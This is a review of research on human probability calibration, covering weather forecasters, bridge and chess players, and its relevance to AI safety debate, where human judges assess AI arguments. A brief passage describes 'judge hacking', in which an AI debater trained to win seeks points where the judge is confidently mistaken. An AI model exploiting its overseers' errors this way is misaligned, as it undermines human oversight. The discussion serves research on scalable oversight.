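# Domain expertise and outcome feedback as predictors of human calibration

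## What calibration is and why expert groups are compared

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the things they judge turn out to be true. If a doctor gives many diagnoses a 70% probability and about 70% of them prove correct, the doctor is well calibrated at that level. Meteorologists began measuring calibration early in the twentieth century and psychologists took it up in the 1950s, largely because many decisions depend on estimates of probabilities that nobody can calculate. Calibration differs considerably between professions. Weather forecasters tend to be well calibrated and many other experts are not, and knowing a subject thoroughly does not guarantee good calibration. Calibration has recently become a practical concern for researchers working on the oversight of AI systems, because some of their methods depend on how far a human judge's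 stated confidence can be trusted.

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the research up to that point, defines a person as calibrated if, in the long run, the proportion of propositions that are true equals the probability the person assigned to them, for every probability they use. We can therefore learn almost nothing about a person's calibration from a single forecast. The review notes that someone who gives a proposition a probability of 0.7 and then learns that it is false has not necessarily made a mistake, but if the same person gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true, something is wrong.

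### A worked example

To draw a calibration curve, a researcher collects many stated probabilities for claims whose truth the researcher knows or will soon learn. The researcher groups the claims by stated probability, calculates the share of true claims in each group, and plots that share against the stated probability. As a hypothetical example, suppose a person judges 50 claims, and 20 turn out to be true.

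| Stated probability | Number of claims | Number true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 70% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |

Perfect calibration would put all four points on the diagonal of the graph. This person's curve is flatter than the diagonal. Claims they thought very unlikely came true twice as often as they expected, and claims they were nearly sure of failed three times in ten. This person is overconfident, which means their stated probabilities are more extreme (nearer to 0 or 1) than the frequencies justify. An underconfident person's curve is steeper than the diagonal. They might say 70% about claims that come true 90% of the time, and 30% about claims that come true 10% of the time.

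Many laboratory studies use a simpler task in which subjects pick one of two answers and then state the probability, from 50% to 100%, that the chosen answer is right. Subjects are overconfident if their average confidence is higher than the percentage of answers they get right.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures overall performance with one number. It is the average, across all claims, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. A claim given 90% adds 0.01 to the total if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. The squared differences for the 50 claims above add up to 11.2, so the score is 0.224. Niu and Harvey (2022) point out in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* that someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. That score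 is therefore a useful benchmark.

One number hides what a person is good or bad at. In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to split the score into parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out the result compactly:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution term + uncertainty

Each part is easy to compute from the table.

- The calibration term (meteorologists call it "reliability") is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share true, with each group counted according to its size. Here it is (20 × 0.1² + 10 × 0² + 10 × 0.2² + 10 × 0.2²) / 50 = 0.020. Zero would be perfect.
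- The resolution term is the average squared gap between each group's share true and the base rate, which is the share of all the claims that are true, here 40%. It comes to (20 × 0.2² + 10 × 0² + 10 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.3²) / 50 = 0.036. Resolution is a person's ability to separate true claims from false ones, whatever numbers they attach to them, so a larger value is better.
- Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240. It depends only on the claims and would be the same for anybody who judged them.

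And 0.020 − 0.036 + 0.240 gives 0.224 again.

Suppose a second person knows only that about 40% of claims of this sort are true, and says "40%" fifty times. Their curve is a single point on the diagonal, so their calibration term is zero. Their resolution term is also zero, because they gave every claim the same probability. They score 0.240, which is worse than the overconfident person's 0.224. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe this strategy as yielding "excellent calibration but no information", and they worried that people in training would drift towards it. Good calibration is therefore useful only alongside some resolution, and a study that reports calibration alone doesn't show how well a judge separates true claims from false ones.

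Calibration is also easier for an outsider to correct than resolution. If we replace the first person's 10%, 40%, 70% and 90% with the observed frequencies (20%, 40%, 50% and 70%), the score improves by exactly the calibration term, 0.020, to 0.204. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but cannot add resolution. Working out the correction, however, requires a long record of judgments. Lichtenstein and colleagues considered a person who says 20% where 35% would be right and 80% where 70% would be right. In their preliminary simulations, the chance that such a person would look perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test could be as high as one half, so a real set of 50 judgments would be very weak evidence of a person's calibration.

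### Two kinds of feedback

Outcome feedback means learning whether each judged event happened, or whether each judged claim was true. *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (Onkal and Muradoglu, 1995) distinguishes it from performance feedback, which tells forecasters how accurate their predictions have been. Calibration feedback is a form of performance feedback that summarizes how often a person's past statements at each probability came true. In the example, telling the person whether each claim was true is outcome feedback, and showing them the table is calibration feedback.

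The list of outcomes contains all the information in the table, but a person would have to keep a tally to extract it, and hardly anyone does. Lichtenstein and colleagues quote the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who point out that people do not naturally group events by the probability they gave them. Without doing so, they cannot discover, for example, that only half of their 90% predictions came true. People also misremember their predictions. Fischhoff and Beyth asked Israeli students for the probabilities of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, and found that the students later remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events that occurred. Someone who misremembers in this way will find little to correct when they look at the outcomes. Benson and Onkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of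 probability forecasters* (1992), found that calibration feedback improved their subjects' calibration, while simple outcome feedback had very little effect.

There is nonetheless a theoretical reason to think outcomes matter. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) concludes that a person should always expect their own probabilities to be calibrated if they know the outcomes of all earlier events before making each new judgment. Without that knowledge, and for events they regard as interchangeable, they should expect calibration only if they also regard the events as independent. For example, if forty claims are all true when one theory is right and all false when it is wrong, a person who thinks the theory is 70% likely to be right can reasonably give each claim a probability of 70%, yet the share true will be either 100% or 0%. If the person had learned whether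 the first claim was true before judging the second, they would have changed the other thirty-nine answers.

### What the early reviews found

The contrast between weather forecasters and other people comes largely from a review that Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips wrote for the US Defense Department in 1976 and then revised. In the first version, they concluded that weather forecasters, who typically had several years' practice in stating probabilities, were quite well calibrated, while people in other experiments were generally quite poorly calibrated and mostly overconfident. Overconfidence was nearly universal when people gave a range for an unknown quantity. The true value should have fallen outside their ranges 2% of the time, but it did so 20% to 50% of the time.

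The 1981 version, *Calibration of Probabilities: The state of the art to 1980*, also concludes in its summary that overconfidence among untrained people depends on the difficulty of the task, and that training improves calibration only to a limited extent. A version of the review appeared the following year as a chapter in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, which is how many later researchers came to know it. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on a research contract that ran from 1980 to 1983, summarises the same literature and gives a typical result of 80% average confidence with 65% of answers right. Calibration was worst when people were surest, and they might be right only 80% of the time when they claimed to be 100% certain.

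Overconfidence grows as questions get harder and gives way to underconfidence on very easy ones, a pattern now called the hard-easy effect. In one experiment in the 1976 review, fifty psychology graduate students answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. The weakest scorers were right on 85% of the easy questions, with an average confidence of 82%, but on only 34% of the hard ones, with an average confidence of 68%. Sorting people and questions by score afterward could produce some of this pattern artificially, so the researchers gave separate hard and easy tests to new groups of 48 and 45 people. They got essentially the same calibration curves.

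People notice difficulty to some extent. Across 16 experiments or parts of experiments, the percentage of right answers ranged from 43 to 92 and average confidence from 65 to 86. The two were closely correlated (0.91), but confidence varied less than half as much as accuracy. Niu and Harvey report a later criticism that experimenters had picked too many misleading questions, but conclude that the effect also occurs in other kinds of task, though it is apparently smaller.

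This makes professions hard to compare, because a group that faces easy questions will look less overconfident than a group that faces hard ones, even if the two groups are equally good at judging what they know. Perceptronics warns that researchers had already made substantial errors by comparing people with different levels of knowledge. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff held difficulty constant, expertise seemed to have no effect on calibration. Psychology graduate students got 76% right on both psychology and general knowledge questions, and their calibration was no different on the two sets.

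Knowing about overconfidence did not fully correct it either. Eight academic experts on confidence judgments answered 500 general-knowledge questions. Their average confidence was slightly below their accuracy, but Perceptronics describes their calibration curves as just as flat as those of untrained people. The experts had lowered all their confidence ratings without getting better at telling what they knew from what they did not.

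The reviews only partly explain the weather forecasters' success. They describe daily practice with probabilities as a natural explanation, but for forecasts of temperature ranges they say it is unclear whether the success came from training, experience, special instructions or the particular quantities being forecast. Much of the evidence about everyone else also came from students answering almanac questions, which is a poor basis for conclusions about working experts. Studies of bridge players, doctors, intelligence analysts and others are useful because these people judge real cases in their own field and differ in how soon and how often they find out whether they were right.

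### Judging claims without a track record

AI safety debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. Irving and colleagues introduced it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer a question and take turns making statements, and a human judge decides which of them wins. In later versions, the debaters break the argument into smaller claims, called subclaims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that must defend a statistical assumption in a social-science paper it has written. Its subclaims might be that particular published studies are correct and support the assumption. Its opponent disputes one subclaim, the first system breaks that one down in turn, and after a fixed number of rounds a person assesses the remaining subclaim. The hope is that the person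 can judge this subclaim well even though they could not have judged the whole paper.

Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), asked judges for probabilities instead of a yes or no, so that a judge who had learned little from a debate could express low confidence. They argued that debate would remain useful even where it could not settle a question, provided that judges were calibrated well enough to avoid being "exploitably confidently wrong". Such errors are exploitable because a debater trained to win has a reason to look for points on which the judge is confident but mistaken. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls this danger "judge hacking", though its finding about human judges, stated in the title, is more encouraging.

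One precaution is to rely more on the better-calibrated judges. The UK's AI Security Institute, in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, lists as an open problem whether giving less weight to less calibrated raters would improve the training of AI systems. But every method described above for identifying those raters starts from a record of stated probabilities and known outcomes. For a subclaim taken from deep inside an AI system's argument, there may be no such record, because nobody has judged a claim of that kind before and perhaps nobody will ever learn the answer. A record from another field can help decide whose probabilities to trust on such a claim only if calibration carries over from one kind of question to another. Lichtenstein and colleagues raised a version of this difficulty in 1976, when they wrote that correcting an expert's probabilities by formula would require being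 quite confident that the new questions were as hard as the ones in the record.

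## Weather forecasters

The early reviews could not explain why weather forecasters were so well calibrated. The usual explanation is that they state a probability every day and soon find out whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, summarized American probability forecasting programs and concluded that forecasters could state well-calibrated probabilities for rain and for high and low temperatures. Meteorology is well suited to testing the explanation because meteorologists also forecast whole seasons, whose outcomes come slowly, and tornadoes, which are rare. If quick and frequent feedback produces good calibration, those forecasts should be less well calibrated than forecasts of the next day's rain.

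### From guidance to gauge

In 1965 the US Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, began to include a probability of rain in its public forecasts nationwide. Forecasters on every shift then produced probabilities that anyone could compare with rain gauge readings. Other parts of the forecast, including temperature, were still given as plain numbers or ranges. Nobody can calculate calibration from a forecast such as "the high tomorrow will be between 70° and 76°" because it doesn't state how sure the forecaster is. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, wrote that meteorology was apparently still the only field that regularly issued probability forecasts to the public.

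A forecaster's working cycle has four steps:

1. A computer model simulates the atmosphere, and a statistical procedure turns its output into a probability by checking how often rain followed similar output in the past. It might calculate, for example, how often rain fell when the model predicted 80% relative humidity. Forecasters call the result "guidance".
2. The forecaster studies the guidance along with other information and states a probability, usually a multiple of 10%, for each of the next few 12-hour periods (today, tonight and tomorrow, for instance).
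3. The official gauge either collects a measurable amount of precipitation (at least 0.01 inch) in that period or it does not. The forecaster can know the answer within a day or two.
4. Someone compares a batch of forecasts with the outcomes, which meteorologists call verification. The Weather Service uses the Brier score for this, as Vescio and Thompson note in *Subjective Tornado Probability Forecasts in Severe Weather Watches*. Krzysztofowicz and Sigrest, for example, tracked the calibration of 6,159 rainfall forecasts from the Pittsburgh office month by month for 1990 to 1995.

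As early as 1967, a Weather Bureau memorandum was titled "Improving precipitation probability forecasts using the Central Region verification printout", so at least some forecasters could see summaries of their past performance as well as the weather itself. Because calibration feedback worked better than outcome feedback in Benson and Onkal's experiment, we should be careful about crediting the forecasters' success to outcomes alone.

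Formal training in probability is a less likely explanation. In 1972 Murphy and Winkler surveyed Weather Service forecasters nationwide and received 689 replies. In *Probability Forecasts* (1974), they reported that the forecasters showed some confusion about probability forecasts, and recommended training them in probability and statistics. About half the forecasters said they were influenced by how they thought the public read the numbers. Some of these forecasters moved their probabilities towards a plain yes or no, and others towards the long-run average, so the published number was not always what the forecaster believed.

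### Temperature ranges in Denver

Between August 1972 and March 1973, four forecasters at the Denver office gave ranges for the day's high and low temperatures. They had been forecasting the weather for 26 years on average but had been stating probabilities for less than six (Murphy and Winkler, 1974, *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*).

Two of the forecasters gave ranges that should contain the true temperature 50% and 75% of the time. To build the ranges, a forecaster first named a temperature that the true one was equally likely to be above or below. He then divided the lower half into two equally likely parts, divided the lowest part again, and did the same for the upper half. In 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the true temperature 45% of the time and the 75% ranges did so 73% of the time. Chance could easily explain these gaps. The ranges were also informative, averaging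 6.2°F and 11.7°F in width, while ranges taken from the previous five years' records for the same month would have averaged 14.8°F and 24.2°F.

The other two forecasters used ranges of fixed width, 5°F and 9°F, and stated how likely each was to contain the temperature. In 122 forecasts, they gave the narrower range an average probability of 60%, but it contained the temperature 46% of the time. They gave the wider range an average probability of 80%, but it contained the temperature 66% of the time. That is almost exactly the result Perceptronics called typical of ordinary people.

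All four men worked in the same office, forecast the same city's weather, and could learn the temperature equally quickly. Quick feedback was therefore not enough to make the second pair well calibrated. With only two people using each method, we can't tell whether the method or the forecasters caused the difference. Choosing between two equally likely halves may be easier than assigning a probability to a range directly. Murphy and Winkler note that even the fixed-width forecasts were less overconfident than the ranges people gave in many other experiments, which they attribute to the forecasters' knowledge of the subject. But that knowledge can't explain a difference between two pairs of experienced forecasters.

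### How much of the calibration belongs to the guidance?

If forecasters copy a well-calibrated computer, their calibration is not evidence about human judgment. Murphy and Winkler tested for this with nine forecasters at Great Falls, Montana, and six at Seattle from December 1972 to March 1973. The forecasters first examined everything except the statistical guidance and stated a probability of precipitation. They then looked at the guidance and stated a second probability.

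On average, the forecasters moved their probabilities about 20% of the way towards the guidance. Someone who had said 30% and then saw guidance of 80% would typically have ended at 40%. Their scores were virtually identical before and after they saw the guidance. The table shows how the final forecasts at Great Falls turned out, next to the guidance for the same occasions, leaving out the lowest and highest probabilities.

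| Stated probability | Forecasters: number of forecasts | Forecasters: share with precipitation | Guidance: number of forecasts | Guidance: share with precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 952 | 2% | 603 | 5% |
| 20% | 526 | 10% | 699 | 9% |
| 30% | 271 | 23% | 364 | 22% |
| 40% | 149 | 25% | 233 | 36% |
| 50% | 172 | 49% | 106 | 44% |
| 60% | 110 | 41% | 23 | 48% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right when they said 50%, but most of their other probabilities were too high. Their forecasts averaged 20%, while precipitation occurred only 12% of the time. Across all the probabilities they used, the calibration term of the Brier score is about 0.009, compared with 0.006 for the guidance and 0.020 for the overconfident person in the previous section's example. This is fairly good calibration, though in a place as dry as Great Falls even a large proportional error, such as saying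 10% when 2% would be right, adds little to the term.

At Seattle the guidance was much worse. It gave a probability of 80% or 90% on 189 occasions, and precipitation followed on only 53% of them. Its calibration term was about 0.034. The forecasters there were better calibrated than the guidance. Murphy and Winkler note that the procedure did not yet properly account for local effects such as mountains, which people who had worked in the area for years presumably knew about.

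So these forecasters' calibration did not come from the guidance percentages they saw that day. But they had already seen all the other information in the office, and they may have learned typical frequencies from guidance on earlier shifts. The experiment is also more than fifty years old, and forecasters with better guidance may rely on it more.

A later comparison also favors the human forecasters, though less directly. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 169,163 forecasts for 42 American cities. Meteorologists at The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, adjusted the computer's forecasts for about the first six days but rarely changed those further ahead. For the nearest days, probabilities from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. The unedited forecasts were poor. Nine days ahead, the computer often gave probabilities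 as low as 0% or as high as 60%, but the share of days with rain ranged only from 12% to 32%. Eight-day forecasts scored 12% worse than always forecasting the average frequency of rain.

Bickel and Kim conclude that the meteorologists added considerable skill. They argue that calibration, unlike resolution, need not get worse as forecasts reach further ahead, since a forecaster who knows less can stay closer to the base rate. The sudden change after day six therefore suggests that the meteorologists' edits improved calibration. But the computer's output for next week may have been much worse than its output for tomorrow, so the comparison doesn't show how well calibrated unedited forecasts for tomorrow would have been.

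The meteorologists also seem to have made The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts less well calibrated at 20%. The channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and rain fell on only 5.5% of those occasions. Bickel and Kim suspect the editing software was the cause. Meteorologists edited a description rather than the probability itself, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and the software then made the smallest adjustment to the numbers that would fit the new description. It counted anything up to 29% as dry, so 5% and 20% both fit a dry description.

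### Nearly 13 million rain forecasts

In a much larger comparison, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* ("PoP" means probability of precipitation), Bickel, Floehr and Kim collected 12.8 million forecasts for 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. The forecasts came from the Weather Service (one to three days ahead), The Weather Channel (one to nine days) and CustomWeather, a commercial supplier (one to 14 days).

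Most of the Weather Service's probabilities failed a strict test of calibration. Among its one-day forecasts, only those of 10% and 90% passed, though 20% and 30% came very close. The errors were modest, with forecasts between 40% and 80% about five percentage points too low. The test could detect very small errors because it used around a quarter of a million forecasts for each lead time in each half of the year. It also assumed that the forecasts were independent, which Bickel and colleagues say is certainly untrue. Some of the Weather Service's apparent tendency to state low probabilities arises because they counted blanks on its website as 0%, when the site generally left out any chance below 20%.

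As Bickel and Kim had argued, among forecasts of reasonable quality, resolution fell as lead time increased, while calibration hardly changed. In the cooler half of the year, the Weather Service's forecasts reduced uncertainty about rain by 47% one day ahead and by 33% three days ahead. Its three-day probabilities also varied less, with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, compared with 30 for its one-day probabilities. The forecasts became more cautious at about the right rate as lead time increased, which is the opposite of what the hard-easy effect would predict.

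The commercial providers did worse beyond about six days. CustomWeather's six-day forecasts were still better than always stating the base rate, but from day seven they were worse. The company's founder explained that it had only coarse data for those days and had to derive probabilities from predicted rainfall. Its two-day forecasts were much better, and many were well calibrated, even though it gave probabilities to the nearest 1%.

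The Weather Channel's errors were partly deliberate. When it gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, rain fell 84% of the time, which was more often than when it said 80%. It also avoided forecasting 50%, because the company believed viewers would take that to mean it didn't know. Rain fell in only about 22% of the periods, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was more than twice as likely as usual. The most common probability in its eight-day forecasts was 60%, which it gave on more than a fifth of the occasions that stayed dry.

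Bickel and Kim described the gap at 50% in December 2008, after working closely with one of the company's meteorologists. It remained in data through October 2010. Anyone at the company could have consulted the outcomes and a published calibration curve, but neither removed a distortion that the company had chosen for the sake of its audience. Published forecasts depend on people, software and company policy, so they are an imperfect measure of any individual forecaster's judgment.

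### Seasonal outlooks

Forecasters at the Climate Prediction Center, a branch of the Weather Service, issue probabilities for whole seasons. They use their judgment to reconcile several kinds of guidance, then give the probability that a season will fall in the coldest, middle or warmest third of past years. They make a similar forecast for precipitation. The earliest three-month season in each set begins two weeks after the forecast, so the forecasters wait about three and a half months for its outcome, and more than 15 months for that of the most distant season.

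*Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) checked four years of these forecasts for 102 areas of the United States. On average, the forecasters gave the warmest third a probability of 34% or 35%, depending on lead time, but it occurred 44% to 49% of the time. They gave the wettest third about 34%, but it occurred 43% to 48% of the time. These errors, roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, are two or three times the Weather Service's typical error when it forecasts mid-range probabilities of next-day rain.

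The cause was a change in the base rate. The forecasters started from the climate of 1961 to 1990, and the late 1990s were warmer and wetter. Apart from this overall error, the same small group of experts was underconfident about warm seasons and overconfident about monthly precipitation in the same years. When their stated probability rose by 10 points, the actual frequency rose by 17 to 22 points for warm seasons but only four to six points for precipitation. Their temperature forecasts still had useful resolution, separating warmer seasons from cooler ones.

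This is what we would expect if slow outcomes harm calibration, but the comparison is imperfect. Neighboring areas tend to be warm or cold together, and the seasons overlap, so four years contain far fewer independent cases than the number of forecasts suggests. A run of warm years could therefore make sensible forecasters look badly calibrated. Still, the delay probably made the seasonal forecasters' calibration worse. A rain forecaster who used the wrong base rate would see dozens of outcomes within a month or two, while the seasonal forecasters had to issue several more sets of outlooks before they saw how the first had turned out.

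### Tornadoes and severe storms

Rare events raise a different difficulty, because outcomes may come quickly and still teach very little. The evidence here is mixed.

In 1997 and 1998, Vescio and Thompson, forecasters at the US Storm Prediction Center, recorded the probability of at least one tornado in each of 166 storm watches just before it was issued. A watch is an official alert for an area where severe storms are likely, and the typical one in their sample covered 25,000 square miles. They used only six probabilities: 1%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. Tornadoes occurred in 47% of the 68 watches they gave a 50% chance. Their calibration term was 0.004, better than the one at Great Falls. Their Brier score was 0.19, compared with about 0.24 for always stating the base rate. The center did not yet include tornado probabilities in its watches, so Vescio and Thompson achieved these results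 without years of official scores for that exact kind of forecast.

However, 166 forecasts by two people who had designed the test are limited evidence. Tornadoes were also not rare in these watches, as 63 of the 166 had at least one. Vescio and Thompson did much worse at predicting strong tornadoes, which were rarer. For each watch, they named the category of the strongest tornado they expected, without giving a probability. They predicted a strong tornado in 52 watches, but only eight of these had one.

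The center's daily outlooks use much lower probabilities. They give the chance of a tornado within 25 miles of a point, at levels from 2% to 60%. In *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher checked 2,922 same-day outlooks issued from 2009 to 2016, and about 1,570 for each of the next two days. The tornado probabilities were consistently too low. Severe wind forecasts were the most skillful and tornado forecasts the least, but the order reversed for the most intense events.

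Herman and colleagues also found no clear trend in skill over the eight years, even though the forecasters learned within a day or so whether their storms had occurred. They may already have been forecasting about as well as the science allowed. Low probabilities are also hard to learn from. If a forecaster says 5% when 8% would be right, it takes roughly 200 independent forecasts to distinguish the error from chance.

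### Questions outside the daily routine

Good calibration on tomorrow's rain doesn't seem to carry over even to closely related questions. In the winter of 1972–73, Murphy and Winkler asked 14 forecasters in St. Louis for the chance of rain at each of five gauges and for the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. Rain at any one gauge is also rain in the area, so the area probability can't logically be lower than the highest gauge probability, and it should usually be higher. It was higher on only 26 of 770 occasions, equal on 685, and lower on 59. The forecasters were used to stating the chance of rain at a typical point in the area, and they seem to have given much the same answer when asked about rain anywhere in it.

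In his 1987 paper on bridge players, the psychologist Gideon Keren cites his own unpublished 1985 finding that meteorologists were no better calibrated than students on general-knowledge questions. An unpublished result is weak evidence, but it fits his argument that people learn calibration from related items, meaning cases similar enough that knowing the outcome of one helps people judge the next. If the finding is right, a meteorologist's excellent record on rain is little reason to trust their judgment on an unfamiliar question.

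## Bridge players, poker players and racetrack bettors

Bridge players, like weather forecasters, judge similar cases repeatedly and soon learn how each one turned out, but they almost never state their expectations as numbers, as forecasters do. Bridge can therefore help to show whether repeated, quick feedback is enough to make people well calibrated.

### A contract and its outcome

Four people play bridge in two partnerships, and each player holds 13 cards. The players first bid in an auction for the right to choose the terms of play. The final bid becomes the contract, which commits one player, the declarer, to winning at least a certain number of the 13 tricks (a trick is a round in which each player puts down one card). A contract of four spades, for example, requires ten tricks. The declarer plays their own cards and those of their partner, the dummy, while the other two players,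 the defenders, try to defeat the contract. Within minutes, everyone at the table knows whether the contract succeeded.

Bridge players have good reasons to estimate a contract's chance of success, as Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022) explain in *Calibration and incentives*. Bidding a contract that is likely enough to succeed is usually worthwhile, but higher-scoring contracts are harder to make. A defender who expects the declarer to fail can "double", which increases the penalty for failure. A player who often misjudges these chances will lose points. But players rarely form an explicit forecast, and they never announce one before the end of play.

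### Keren's experts and amateurs

In *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge*, Keren (1987) asked 16 expert players and 28 amateurs to estimate, after the bidding, the probability that the declarer would make the contract. All four players at a table judged the same contract, so there were only a quarter as many separate outcomes as estimates.

| | Experts | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 16 | 28 |
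| Estimates | 448 | 672 |
| Separate outcomes | 112 | 168 |
| Average probability minus share of contracts that succeeded | −4.6 points | +10.7 points |
| Estimates that gave success a probability of 100% | 2.5% | 29% |
| Share of those contracts that succeeded | 100% | 78% |

The experts expected slightly too few contracts to succeed, and the amateurs expected too many. The two groups differed most in how often they claimed to be certain. The amateurs gave a 100% chance of success in almost three out of ten estimates, and more than a fifth of those contracts failed. These roughly 43 errors account for 6.4 of the 10.7 percentage points. Perceptronics reported similar results for ordinary people.

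Keren also found signs of wishful thinking, since players' estimates leaned towards the result that their own side wanted.

These samples are small. The experts' perfect record when certain comes from about 11 estimates, which might concern as few as three contracts. With 112 outcomes, luck could easily move the share of successful contracts by four or five percentage points, so we can't tell whether the experts were really a little pessimistic. Luck is much less likely to explain the amateurs' error, which is more than twice as large and comes from more contracts.

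### Related items and the two processes

Keren attributed the experts' success partly to the fact that bridge contracts are related items. Almost every deal is new, but the same situations recur. Many contracts depend, for instance, on which defender holds a missing king, and a player who has seen a hundred such contracts has some idea of how often they succeed. General-knowledge questions are mostly unrelated, so someone who learns that they were wrong about the capital of Brazil is no better prepared for a question about the longest river in Europe, though they might conclude that they are generally overconfident.

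On Keren's account, practice and feedback on related items improve two processes:

1. The player builds a mental model of the case. In bridge this means working out who probably holds which cards, how the play might go, and what could defeat the contract.
2. The player translates a feeling of certainty into a number.

Either process can fail while the other works well. Suppose one player forgets that a single defender might hold all the missing trumps, and so is too sure of some contracts. Another player considers every danger and correctly feels that a contract is very likely to succeed, but writes 100% for a feeling that is right only 80% of the time. Statistical correction could fix the second player's numbers but not the first player's, because the first player has not distinguished the contracts that carry that danger from those that don't.

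Keren's amateurs had also played for years, and they learned whether a contract had succeeded just as quickly as the experts did. So feedback alone was not enough for good calibration, even with related items. The experts may have had more practice or made better use of what they saw, as Keren's account suggests, but the difference could have other causes.

Expert bridge players may differ from amateurs partly because of selection. Judging a contract's chances well helps a player win, so people who were already good at it may have been more likely to become experts. Serious players also learn many of the odds directly. They know, for example, that if the opponents hold five cards of a suit, the cards will divide three and two about 68% of the time. This lets them calculate part of a contract's chances instead of translating a feeling into a number. Amateurs' contracts may also be harder to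 judge, because they depend more on somebody's mistakes. A comparison of two existing groups can't separate these explanations from the effects of feedback.

We also can't observe the two processes separately, since each estimate is a single number. But the amateurs' heavy use of 100% suggests that translation was at least part of their problem, because hardly any contract is completely safe before the first card is played, and a player who thought about it for a moment would probably agree.

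### Paying amateurs to be accurate

Krawczyk and Wilamowski tested whether a lack of effort might explain the amateurs' results, using four amateur tournaments in Warsaw in 2019. One of their two conditions repeated Keren's procedure, and the other added a reward for accuracy. Players wrote a probability on a card after the auction and before the first lead, then folded the card so nobody else could see it. In all, 190 players made 2,318 predictions, an average of about 12 each out of the 27 deals they played.

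The Warsaw players were poorly calibrated. About 40% of the contracts they rated as impossible or very unlikely succeeded, while only about 75% of those they rated as certain or almost certain did. The second figure is close to the 78% that Keren found among amateurs more than thirty years earlier. The Warsaw players' predictions averaged 69%, which the regression results imply was roughly eight percentage points too high. Contracts they rated as more likely succeeded more often, so the predictions had some resolution, but they were spread much too widely.

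Paying players for accuracy made no difference to their calibration. In two tournaments, the researchers drew three participants at random and gave each of them 100 zloty (about 23 euros) regardless of accuracy. In the other two, they paid three randomly drawn participants between 0 and 200 zloty each, depending on their average Brier score. Krawczyk and Wilamowski conclude that the players' poor calibration came from intellectual limitations rather than a lack of motivation, but they acknowledge that the incentives may have been too weak or that the players may already have been trying.

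The incentives look weak. About 40 people took part in each tournament with accuracy payments, so a player had less than one chance in ten of being drawn. If the prize rose evenly as the score improved, cutting a Brier score from 0.25 to 0.20 would have added 10 zloty to a player's possible prize. The researchers also told players only that accuracy would affect the payment, without explaining the formula in detail. The experiment shows that a small, rather vague reward didn't help, but leaves open whether a large one would.

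The Warsaw study also tested for wishful thinking. The declarer and the dummy both want the contract to succeed, but of the two only the declarer can influence the result. Declarers and dummies should therefore both give higher probabilities than defenders if hope inflates predictions, but only declarers should if people overrate their own skill. Unlike Keren, Krawczyk and Wilamowski found neither pattern. Defenders, who wanted the contract to fail, overestimated its chances about as much as the declaring side did. Krawczyk and Wilamowski suggest that some players may protect themselves from disappointment by lowering their estimates, since a declarer who has just written 95% will feel worse about failing.

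Hope is therefore not a good explanation for the Warsaw players' errors. The disagreement between the two studies is still hard to settle, because several predictions again depended on the same outcome. When the researchers counted every Warsaw prediction separately, for example, men's average error was about six points lower than women's, a statistically significant difference. When they counted each player once, the difference was half as large and could easily have been due to chance. An apparent effect of role in a smaller study could have arisen in the same way.

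Krawczyk and Wilamowski's much larger sample supports Keren's finding that amateurs are poorly calibrated. It included no experts, so the finding that experts do better depends on Keren's 16 players.

### Predicting one's own results

Bridge players also get feedback on their own play, and many seem to learn little from it. Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, followed competitive players at a local club for two months. The players predicted how well they would do before each session and received their results afterward. They remained overconfident throughout, weaker players more so than stronger ones.

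The players knew how they ranked against one another and remembered their past results without bias. So faulty memory, which affected Fischhoff and Beyth's students, can't explain why these players still expected to do better next time. Simons suggests a form of irrational optimism was responsible.

Chess players show the same tendency in a much larger study by Heck, Benjamin, Chabris and Simons, described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*. All 3,088 participants belonged to chess organizations that publish a rating for each player and update it after every match. About 60% said their rating was lower than they deserved, four times as many as said it was too high. Players with average ratings expected to win six out of ten games against an opponent with the same rating. A year later, at least 90% of the overconfident players had not reached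 the rating they thought they deserved.

These studies probably exaggerate how badly people learn from feedback in general, because people have a personal stake in their own ability that they don't have in most other questions. Estimating whether a bridge contract will succeed falls between judging one's own ability and judging events outside one's control, because the result depends partly on how well the forecaster plays.

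### Poker players

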